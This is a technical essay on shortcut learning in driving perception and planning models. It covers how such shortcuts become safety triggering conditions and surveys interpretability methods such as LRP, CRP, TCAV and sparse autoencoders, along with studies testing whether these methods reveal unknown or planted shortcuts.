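Texture is another possible shortcut. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) tested 23 segmentation models, which assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. They smoothed away the texture in one set of images and scrambled the shapes in another. On Cityscapes, the convolutional model DeepLabV3+ normally scored 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match with the labels. Its score fell to 0.18 without texture and 0.35 with scrambled shapes. The score of SegFormer, a transformer, fell from 0.82 to about 0.40 in both tests.

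Cars will not encounter scrambled streets, and texture is a real property of objects, so these results show a dependence that might cause failures, not a specific failure. However, models that were more robust to the removal of texture also tended to be more robust to noise, blur and changes of contrast, with a rank correlation of 0.76 on Cityscapes.

In depth estimation, a real regularity can become a shortcut. A car's camera sits at a fixed height, so on flat ground a distant object touches the road higher up in the image than a near one. *GVDepth* (2024) deliberately uses this as a depth cue. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (Van Dijk, 2019) found that the MonoDepth network had learned the same cue without being designed to. The network relied on an obstacle's vertical position in the image, not its apparent size.

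That cue depends on the camera's angle. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a vehicle 50 metres away meets the ground 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If the car's nose dips by half a degree under braking, the same vehicle appears to be about 70 metres away. A network that fully corrected for the tilt would avoid this error, but Van Dijk found that MonoDepth corrected for it only partially.

End-to-end driving models plan a path directly from sensor data, so their shortcuts can directly affect the manoeuvre. One known shortcut is relying on ego status (the car's own speed and the route command). On nuScenes, an older driving benchmark, models with no camera input got surprisingly good scores from ego status alone.

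Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, ran a similar experiment on newer benchmarks. They replaced a planner's view of the current scene with information stored from earlier drives past the same place, which could include the road layout but not the current traffic. After retraining, the planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, against 93.7 with cameras. Each NAVSIM test covers only four seconds of driving, and the car's initial speed can reveal that the human driver had already begun to brake. On Bench2Drive, where routes are longer and start from a standstill, the score fell from 61.0 to 34.7.

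These results show that a planner could get a high NAVSIM score without seeing the traffic, but they don't show that planners with cameras ignore it. To test whether the original planner had memorised places, Löwens and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from its training data and tested it there. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7.

### From shortcut to triggering condition

In ISO 21448 terms, a shortcut is a functional insufficiency, and the road situation that exposes it is the triggering condition. A developer who discovers a shortcut therefore still has to work out when the cue appears without the target, or the target without the cue.

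The first step is to identify the cue, and even a plausible candidate has to be tested. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) examined common explanations for errors in depth estimation, such as reflective surfaces and thin objects. Only one of its four tests with edited images supported the proposed cause. The images were not of driving, but the Bosch lidar experts also suspected a cause, vehicle activity, that their test rejected.

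A driving model's own explanation is also weak evidence. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied four models that write out their reasons before they plan a path. Changing the meaning of those reasons altered the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras. (The next section covers methods for finding cues inside a model.)

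If the cue is the crosswalk stripes, the developer next searches the operational design domain for places where pedestrians and stripes occur separately. Pedestrians cross without visible stripes between junctions, at roadworks, and where snow or wear has hidden the paint. Stripes without pedestrians are also common and might cause false alarms, although the detectors in *ContextShift* mainly produced misses.

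The developer can then write down a potential triggering condition, such as "a pedestrian in the car's path with no visible crosswalk markings within ten metres". People can check whether a scene fits this description without knowing how the detector reacted. They can also count how often the condition occurs, so it can be included as a term in the sum that Putze and colleagues use to estimate risk.

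By comparison, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, start from broad weaknesses of neural networks. For lack of generalisation, they identify a fatal collision as a possible consequence and set the goal of reliable detection "in diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". That goal is reasonable, but developers can't test it as it stands, whereas a named cue gives them something specific to test.

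The developer still has to find out whether the error affects the vehicle's behaviour. A recall of 60% per image could mean that the detector detects each pedestrian in six images out of ten. If its misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so at ten images a second it would rarely take more than half a second to detect a pedestrian. But the stripes are usually missing from every image of the same approach, so the recall could also mean that the detector never detects four pedestrians in ten. Testing single images can't distinguish these cases, so the developer has to run whole approaches, with tracking and planning included, and see whether the car brakes in time.

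If it doesn't, the potential trigger becomes an actual one. The missing crosswalk in the Tempe crash mattered because of a gap in the specification, but a learned shortcut could make a missing crosswalk a trigger even in a car whose specification mentions jaywalkers.

### Harmless, masked and nameless shortcuts

Some shortcuts are harmless where the system is used. Suppose a detector relies on the road surface beneath a vehicle, and the function works only on motorways. Nearly every vehicle there is directly on the road. A car on a trailer is not, but the system should still react to the trailer. The detector would fail on a vehicle in a field, but the shortcut has no triggering condition within the operational design domain. The developer should still record the shortcut and why it is harmless, because that reason may no longer hold if a later version also works on farm tracks or ferries.

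Other shortcuts stay hidden because another sensor makes up for them. If the camera misses a pedestrian without stripes but the lidar detects her, the car still brakes. ISO would call this a multiple-point insufficiency, and its trigger must also include whatever makes the lidar fail.

A developer can't use a lidar detector's average recall to estimate how often it will find pedestrians that the camera detector misses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over the same nuScenes scenes. Both found 28.4% of the pedestrians, only the camera found 13.7%, only the lidar found 20.8%, and neither found 37.1%. The lidar detector therefore found 67% of the pedestrians that the camera detector had found, but only 36% of those it had missed. Distance and occlusion probably explain much of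 this difference, since they affect both sensors, and the figures don't measure shortcuts.

The two detectors might also share a shortcut if they learned from the same recordings. For example, a lidar detector could rely on the dropped kerbs or traffic-light poles near crosswalks. In a system that combines the sensors, a trained network often sets the weight given to each one. Cao and colleagues point out that nobody can audit those learned weights before deployment, so a correct lidar detection may not be enough to make the car brake.

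The translation is hardest when nobody can name the cue. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that rely on fine patterns almost invisible to people, and others whose decisions depend on a single pixel. An engineer cannot search the operational design domain for a pattern that nobody can describe.

A developer may still be able to describe when a cue fails without knowing what the cue is. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there. Before anyone noticed the token, the developer could usefully have described the trigger as "a scan from a new hospital". For a car, the trigger might be a new camera model, a change in image processing or a city absent from the training data. Such a description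 is broader than the real cause, so it may lead the developer to restrict the system more than necessary.

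## How interpretability methods find shortcuts

Searching for errors cannot reveal a shortcut that works on all the available data. Interpretability methods examine which parts of the input or which internal computations a model's outputs depend on, so they can identify a possible shortcut cue, such as crosswalk stripes, even in images the detector got right.

These methods differ most in how much a person has to know before starting. Some can only check a cue that somebody already suspects, while others can reveal a cue that nobody had in mind, though a person has to recognise it.

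### Passing relevance back through a network

An attribution map shows how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a common way to compute one. The analyst needs an image, the trained model with its weights, and an output to explain, such as the score for "pedestrian". The analyst does not need to list suspected cues beforehand.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, simple units that add up weighted signals from the layer below. The network first processes the image as usual. The LRP software then treats the score as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed:

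R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the layer above, usually the activation of i multiplied by the connection weight. R_j is the relevance that neuron j has already received.

Suppose a small detector computes its pedestrian score by adding the contributions of two neurons, one that responds to upright figures and one that responds to white stripes. In one image, the figure neuron contributes 2 and the stripe neuron 6, so the score is 8 and the neurons receive relevance of 2 and 6. That relevance is then divided between two regions of the image, the person and the road. Three quarters of the figure neuron's signal came from the person and a quarter from the road, so its relevance splits into 1.5 and 0.5. The stripe neuron's signal came entirely from the road, so the road receives all 6. In the finished map, the person has 1.5 and the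 road has 6.5, which still add up to 8. The map shows that most of the evidence for a pedestrian came from the road.

The rule becomes unstable when some contributions are negative. If two neurons contribute +6 and −5, the total is 1, and they receive 6 and −5 times the relevance of the neuron above them. With contributions of +6 and −5.9, they would receive 60 and −59 times that relevance. One variant of LRP adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this, and another counts only positive contributions, which here would give all the relevance to the first neuron. Different variants can produce different maps from the same network and image.

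LRP also differs from computing a gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Making a white stripe a little whiter might not change the score, even though the stripe contributed most of it.

### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Both recognised horses very accurately. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a small copyright mark that nobody had noticed before, and the classifier had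 learned to recognise it.

The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs. The Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

These edits are much better evidence than the map, because only the tag changed. They also test whether the model may miss a horse when the tag is absent or report one when only the tag is present. A developer who erases the stripes under a pedestrian should therefore also paint stripes on an empty road.

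### Sorting thousands of maps

A person had to look through the maps to notice the tag, which is slow with thousands of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person only has to inspect a few from each group.

The analyst chooses a class, such as "horse", and computes an LRP map for every image of interest. Software shrinks the maps to the same small size, which speeds up comparison and removes fine detail. It then applies spectral clustering, which links each map to those most similar to it and separates the maps into groups with few links between them. If there are four groups, a matrix computed from the links has four eigenvalues close to zero, followed by a clear jump to the fifth. The position of this jump, called an eigengap, suggests how many groups to look at. A person then inspects examples from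 each group and decides whether the model is recognising the class in a sensible way.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse images. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two, they highlighted the source tag, on upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. The analyst had to recognise the tag in the examples but did not need to know about it beforehand.

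SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed sound. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the images at the borders. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

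Camera software in a car also crops, scales and pads images, so it could conceivably produce a similar artefact. SpRAy compares maps by where the relevance falls in the picture. That works well for padding or a tag in the corner, though even the tag ended up in two groups, presumably because its position differed between upright and wide photographs. Crosswalk stripes can be anywhere in a camera image, so a developer would probably have to crop each map around the pedestrian before clustering.

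### Many boxes instead of one label

A classifier gives a whole picture one label, so the score to explain is obvious, but a detector outputs many boxes. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adapts relevance propagation to models with many outputs. The analyst picks one box and starts from its class score, with the relevance of every other output set to zero. Each box gets its own map, so a street with twelve detected pedestrians produces twelve maps. For a segmentation model, the analyst can start from all the pixels labelled "bus" or only from those on the wheels of the bus.

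Because the relevance comes from the class score, the map explains why the detector classified an object as a pedestrian, but not why it placed the box where it did. A position error can affect braking as much as a classification error.

A missed pedestrian is harder to explain because there may be no box to start from. The analyst could use one of the low-scoring candidates that a detector often produces and later discards, but in the *ContextShift* experiments, the detectors had proposed no box for most of the objects they missed. Maps are therefore most useful for explaining successful detections, where a shortcut can remain hidden.

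Another weakness of plain maps is that, for detectors, they often look much like the bounding box, so the analyst learns little from them. Dreyer and colleagues addressed this with concept relevance propagation (CRP), which produces a separate map for each pattern the network has learned.

The analyst first chooses a layer. In a convolutional network, each layer has channels, and each channel responds to one kind of pattern anywhere in the image. The software passes relevance back as before, but at the chosen layer it keeps only one channel's relevance and sets the rest to zero. The relevance that reaches the pixels shows which parts of the image the channel responded to. The software then collects the images in which the channel was most relevant and crops them to the important part. A person looks at the crops and names the pattern.

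A channel can depend on simpler ones. For example, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) traced a channel for "animal on branch" back to channels for feathers, threads or fur together with horizontal structures.

For each channel, Dreyer and colleagues also calculated a context score, averaged over many detections:

context score = positive relevance outside the object's box / all positive relevance

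A score near 1 means the channel gets nearly all its evidence from the surroundings. An analyst can rank the channels by this score and inspect the highest first, without having a particular cue in mind. In the YOLOv6 detector, channels that contributed to detecting people represented kites, horses, beaches and splashing water.

To check the context scores, the researchers replaced the backgrounds with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The correlation between this change and the context score ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 across the four models. It was lowest for the only model trained on street scenes, a segmentation network for Cityscapes.

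The most direct evidence of a shortcut came from YOLOv6, which used channels for dogs when detecting frisbees. After the researchers painted a dog out of one picture, the detector missed the frisbee. But across pictures with both a dog and a frisbee, switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by only about 6%. The detector could usually detect the frisbee without the dog, but the missed frisbee shows what can happen when the other evidence is weak.

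The model relied more on people to recognize surfboards than on surfboards to recognize people. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. Counting which objects almost never appear without a particular other object may therefore be an easy way to choose which cues to examine in driving data, but it only works if the other object has been labelled.

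The method still leaves many patterns for a person to inspect. With the LRP variant that Dreyer and colleagues considered a good compromise, 18% to 42% of the channels accounted for 80% of the relevance, depending on the model. In a layer with 512 channels, that would be roughly 90 to 210 patterns.

### Checking a cue that has a name

A developer who already suspects the stripes can test for them more directly. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs), which represent a concept as a direction in a network's activations. The analyst collects photographs that contain the concept, for example 100 pictures of crosswalk stripes, and a set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV is the direction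 perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, so moving activations in this direction makes them more "stripe-like".

If the classifier can separate the two sets, the network encodes stripes, but it may not use them to detect pedestrians. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) addresses this. For each pedestrian image, the analyst calculates whether a small step in the direction v of the concept would raise the pedestrian score h:

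S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

TCAV score = number of pedestrian images with S(x) > 0 / number of pedestrian images

If moving a layer's activations slightly toward a concept would raise the class score in 80 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.8. The analyst then compares this with the TCAV scores for random directions to see whether the difference is significant. The TCAV score depends only on the share of images in which the class score would rise, so 80 tiny increases give the same result as 80 large ones.

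According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a CAV can be inconsistent between layers, depend on where the concept appears in the image, or be entangled with another concept. A CAV for stripes risks being entangled with asphalt, because nearly all pictures of crosswalks contain both. An analyst could use pictures of asphalt without stripes as the comparison set, but only after realising that asphalt might be a problem.

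TCAV cannot reveal a cue that the developer has not thought of. A developer could test stripes, traffic lights and dropped kerbs, find no strong effect, and still have a detector that relies on an untested cue.

### Bringing up cues without names

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, started instead from the network's own neurons. SemanticLens collects the images that activate each neuron most strongly and crops them to the relevant part. About 30 images per neuron were enough in their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As in Domino, a second network turns pictures and words into embeddings. The average embedding of a neuron's crops represents that neuron.

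With SemanticLens, an analyst can search for "watermark" and find the neurons that respond to watermarks. The software can also compare each neuron with a list of expected labels. If none fits better than an empty label, the neuron stays unlabelled and a person should inspect it. This can reveal a cue that isn't on the list.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to a network that recognises oxen. Labels such as "horns" and "ploughing" matched many of the relevant neurons, but some neurons matched no label. In the images that activated these neurons, the researchers found palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear with oxen in ImageNet.

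They then generated pictures that contained these cues but no ox. A single cue had little effect, and the network's scores almost perfectly separated these pictures from pictures of real oxen. When a person, a cart and palm trees appeared together, the scores separated them less well, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half the pictures. A developer who tested each cue separately could have dismissed all three.

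For all 26 other classes examined, the network also used background or otherwise unsuitable concepts, such as snow for shovels and children for screwdrivers. If driving detectors are similar, deciding which of their many shortcuts matter will be harder than finding one.

A neuron can also have more than one meaning. Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 179 in one layer as responding to long-furred animals on grass, but elsewhere they link the same neuron to Indian people. This may be an error, but many neurons do respond to several unrelated things. Networks appear to represent more patterns than they have neurons, so patterns have to share neurons.

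Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate them. An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of one layer of the model under study. It approximates each list of activations x as a combination of learned patterns, or features:

x ≈ Dz

D is a dictionary of features, usually with more features than x has numbers, and z gives the strength of each feature in this image. Training minimises the difference between x and Dz while keeping most entries of z at zero, for instance by keeping only the 64 largest. Because the SAE has to describe each image with a few features, each feature tends to represent something more specific than a neuron does. The analyst doesn't need concept labels to train the SAE, but has to name the features afterwards from example images, as with CRP.

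SAEs first became popular for language models, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extended them to several types of vision model. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether SAEs could recover known visual categories without being given their names, and they did so better than older methods on almost every measure. The paper claims no new findings about the world. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses that still need testing, and a safety analysis should do the same. The absence of a feature proves little because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the analyst may have chosen the wrong layer, dictionary size or data.

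### Sparse autoencoders in driving models

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied SAEs to GTRS and iPad, two end-to-end driving models that score possible paths and choose the best one. They trained the SAEs on the layer just before the scoring, where the models have already combined the camera images with the car's speed and route command.

A dictionary with 256 features, of which 64 could be active at once, reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the activations of GTRS and gave the clearest separate features for speed, acceleration and route. Larger dictionaries spread this information over several features. They were also more likely to memorise individual recordings, because the dataset, NAVSIM, contains many scenes from the same drives.

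To name the features, the researchers looked at the scenes that activated each one most, grouped features that tended to be active together, and used CRP to trace them back to the camera image. They found groups for intersections, straight roads and following another vehicle. They caution that the CRP maps can be misleading, because a feature for weather or lighting has no particular location, and because the structure of GTRS can produce strong relevance in the centre of the image whatever the feature represents.

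GTRS has a separate output for each aspect of a good path, including progress, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard replaced each feature with its average value and measured how much each output changed. The features for "car ahead" affected all the outputs. An effect on progress and collisions makes sense, and the effect on the collision outputs was much stronger for paths that would hit the car in front. But they also affected the score for obeying traffic lights, which the researchers attribute to a correlation in the training data, where a close vehicle in front often means that the car is approaching a junction or a light.

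This cue is a candidate shortcut in a driving model, and a developer could turn it into potential triggering conditions, such as a red light with no vehicle in front or a vehicle in front that drives through a red light. The analysis used only the ten scenes that activated each feature most, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on the cue in ordinary driving.

The researchers tested the iPad planner by removing one camera at a time. Removing the rear camera changed none of the features and had no measurable effect on the output. A planner that doesn't use its rear camera could change lanes in front of a fast car approaching from behind. The researchers suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM may have the same problem. An analyst can discover it by switching off each input in turn, without first suspecting a particular object.

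*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) studies a smaller planner that uses a single front camera. Its SAE features revealed the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, although nobody had labelled them. The researchers also edited the camera images and compared how the features responded with what happened when they turned the same features up or down. The two results agreed only moderately, and some features that responded to a visible change had little effect on braking. An analyst who looked only at what activates a feature could therefore wrongly conclude that it affects driving. The tests were "open-loop", meaning that the planner's choices did not affect the camera images it received next.

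### Lidar and combined sensors

Lidar produces a cloud of points, so an attribution map has to score individual points. *OccAM's Laser* (2022) does this without access to the detector's internals. The software removes random subsets of points, runs the detector on the rest, and records how each detection changes. Points whose removal tends to degrade a detection get a high score. Each detected object gets its own map, which reflects its predicted location as well as its class. For example, a pedestrian's map that highlighted points on a nearby traffic-light pole would suggest a shortcut.

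A point cloud is large and gets sparser with distance. The software adjusts the share of points it removes to the local density, because removing the same share everywhere would erase distant objects almost completely while hardly affecting close ones. *FFAM* (2024) argues that this kind of method needs many runs and still can't try every combination of points. It also describes faster methods for camera detectors, such as ODAM, which uses gradients from a single detected object to produce its map.

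When a system combines camera and lidar, its internal features mix signals from both. According to *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), this makes it hard to tell how much each sensor contributed to a detection and makes failures harder to diagnose. The paper separates the contributions layer by layer, which could help a developer check whether the lidar compensates for a shortcut in the camera detector.

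Cao and colleagues analysed which properties of an object went with disagreement between the separate camera and lidar detectors. They chose this over examining the combined model's internals because an explanation of one architecture may not apply to another. For 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, the camera detector found the object and the lidar detector missed it. These camera-only detections were most common 10 to 30 metres from the car, a range in which designers usually trust the lidar more.

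This approach is easier to audit, but it only uses properties the dataset records, such as distance, direction, size, visibility and object type. If both detectors relied on dropped kerbs near crosswalks, the analysis could not reveal this.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a changed version of an input that leads to a different output. For an image x and a model f, the software looks for an image x′ that

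minimises the distance between x and x′, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The analyst compares the original image with the altered one, and the difference between them shows what the decision depended on. If slightly repainting the road makes a pedestrian disappear from the detector's output, the detector was probably relying on a cue on the road.

The smallest change in pixel values that changes a model's decision is often a pattern too faint for people to see, which shows that the model is fragile but doesn't identify a cue. The software therefore has to restrict the changes to ones a person can interpret, such as edits to whole regions or objects. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) describes a method that searches for compact regions that change the decision when altered, then adds the altered images to the training data.

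A search over regions can find a cue that nobody suspected, but an analyst who chooses the edit, such as removing the dog or the stripes, must already have a cue in mind. Several experiments described earlier were counterfactual tests of this kind, including the tag pasted on the Ferrari and the rotated purple coupe in the SCROD tests.

An edit can also cause errors because it looks strange, as the masked roads in the last section may have done. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) raises this problem for deletion tests, in which analysts remove the pixels that a map marks as important and measure how far the detector's score falls. Repainting the road realistically is better, but the result then depends on the quality of the image generator.

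When a driving model writes out its reasons, the analyst can edit that text as well as the image. Manalu and colleagues found a weak link between the written reasons and the model's path across different benchmarks and architectures, so editing the image is a better way to find out which visual cue such a model uses.

### Several shortcuts at once

A detector may rely on stripes in some images and on traffic lights in others, and an average over all its maps would mix the two patterns. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for separating them. It requires two models besides the one under audit. A reference model learns the same task from data in which the suspected cue is balanced, so using the cue helps it little. An attribute model learns to recognise the cue.

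One test used pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The audited model learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds on data in which 98% of the waterbirds had water backgrounds and 98% of the landbirds had land backgrounds. The reference model learned from equal numbers of each combination of bird and background, and the attribute model learned to tell the backgrounds apart.

For each test image, the software computes an attribution map from all three models, divides the maps into a grid, and ranks the cells by how much they contributed. Call the rankings u for the audited model, v for the attribute model and w for the reference model. The software removes from u and v whatever w can predict by linear regression, and correlates the remainders:

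shortcut score = corr(u − û(w), v − v̂(w))

where û(w) and v̂(w) are the predictions. A high score means that the audited model and the attribute model emphasise similar places for reasons the proper task doesn't explain. A matching calculation, with the roles of v and w exchanged, gives a task score. The software then works out how much each cell added to the two scores and groups images with similar patterns, into eight groups in the main experiments. A person sees an average map for each group, typical images and the group's error rate.

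In one test, a model learned to recognise blond hair from images of faces in which most of the blond people were women. In one of the groups, the model was wrong about nine of the ten most typical images. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, as one would expect if the model used signs of gender to decide hair colour. The researchers also used the groups to rank held-out images by risk of error, and the riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

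The researchers then weakened the model's internal signals from shortcut regions and strengthened those from task regions. For one type of model on the bird images, this reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of bird and background by 9.7 percentage points. Weakening signals in randomly shuffled places widened the gap by 7.1 points, so the locations on the maps mattered. But the model doesn't always rely on a highlighted cell, because two models can also agree by both giving a cell less weight than expected.

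Besides birds and faces, the datasets covered chest X-rays, tissue samples and skin images. None showed roads, and the researchers had deliberately introduced the correlations the method was meant to find. The grid also works best when objects appear in roughly the same place in every image, as in portraits, which is rarely true of street scenes.

To use the method for crosswalks, a developer would have to label which pedestrians are on stripes, collect a balanced training set, and train two extra models. With the labels alone, the developer could compare the detector's recall for pedestrians on and off the stripes. The method would also show where in the image the evidence lies and whether it takes several forms. Achara and colleagues suggest using slice discovery to find candidate attributes and then examining them one at a time, so a person or another tool has to identify the cue before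 their method can be used.

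## Whether these methods find shortcuts nobody expected

A developer who already suspects that a detector relies on crosswalk stripes only needs to confirm it, for example by erasing the stripes from some images. Choosing the right cue from a list that also includes traffic lights and dropped kerbs is harder. Discovery is hardest, because there is no list and the searcher has to notice the cue and realise that the detector relies on it. Only discovery can reveal a trigger that nobody had in mind, so it is needed for Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios.

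Lapuschkin and colleagues found that models were relying on a copyright tag on horse pictures and blue padding around aeroplanes, though they weren't looking for either shortcut. But nobody knows how many other shortcuts those models had, so such successes don't give a detection rate. To measure one, researchers plant a shortcut by altering the training data so that a model learns a known cue, then check whether a method, or a person using it, finds that cue.

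### Maps that barely change

An attribution map cannot show what a model has learned if the map would look the same for an untrained model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each layer. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

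Plain gradient maps changed a great deal, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the correlation between the signed pixel scores and those in the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. But the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible, so a person could have mistaken the map of a largely random network for a sensible explanation. This also matters for LRP, because its variant with a small constant in the denominator is equivalent to gradient times input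 in some common networks.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) softened the verdict by showing that the results of the random-weights test depend on the task and the images. On pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and produced maps that clearly differed from those of a random network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors. The random-weights test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that its maps change substantially when the weights are random. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the model, but the map may still not help anyone find a shortcut.

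### A tag nobody mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that next step. They planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a text tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background. Each cue accompanied a single class. To check whether a model had learned a cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a model "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time.

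They then compared maps using a similarity score, where 1 means identical. The table shows the range of scores for the tag across four attribution methods and three datasets. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

| Question | Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the map show a known tag? | Spurious model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.47–0.88 |
| Do images without the tag give the model away? | Spurious and normal models on untagged images | 0.32–0.75 |
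| Does the map accuse a sound model? | Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.41–0.81 |

The overlap between the first and last rows is the most worrying result. The maps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A map that highlights crosswalk stripes is therefore weak evidence that a detector relies on them.

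Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the middle row that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but their numbers are less clear-cut. Without guided backpropagation, the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps differed even on untagged images. In practice, though, an analyst has no normal counterpart of the model to compare with, and a map of an untagged image cannot point to the tag.

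TCAV, which tests a concept the analyst supplies, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only legitimate medical concepts, the results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Both the maps and TCAV had difficulty detecting the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups knew that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table shows median ratings.

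| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed people who used TCAV rejected the spurious model. Among uninformed people, every type of explanation lowered the spurious model's rating from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt rather than rejection. With influential training images, the normal model also got a 3, so the doubt in that case was not specific to the spurious model. The ratings also don't show whether anyone could have named the cue, which a developer would need to do to write down a triggering condition.

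Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. Using simple pictures of geometric shapes, they trained 100 models with a planted square, stripe or noise pattern and 100 without. They trained a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from. On one dataset, it was right at least 98% of the time with attribution maps from models not used in its training. This was true even for images of unaffected classes without the planted cue, where people could see nothing suspicious. On the other dataset, its accuracy with attribution maps was 72% to 83%.

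However, the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted cue and 70 without it. A developer with one detector and an unknown shortcut has no such training set, and building one would require already knowing the cue. The experiment shows that a shortcut leaves traces in an explanation, but it doesn't provide a way to find an unexpected shortcut.

### Eight possible answers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. Four were small patches, such as a smiley. Four were styles that changed the whole picture, such as a wood-grain texture. The other four were ordinary objects. The researchers relabelled some training photographs that contained these objects, so that the model learned, for example, to label a picture containing a fork as a cicada.

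In an easy version of the task, 16 attribution methods were given pictures that already contained a patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than an edge detector did.

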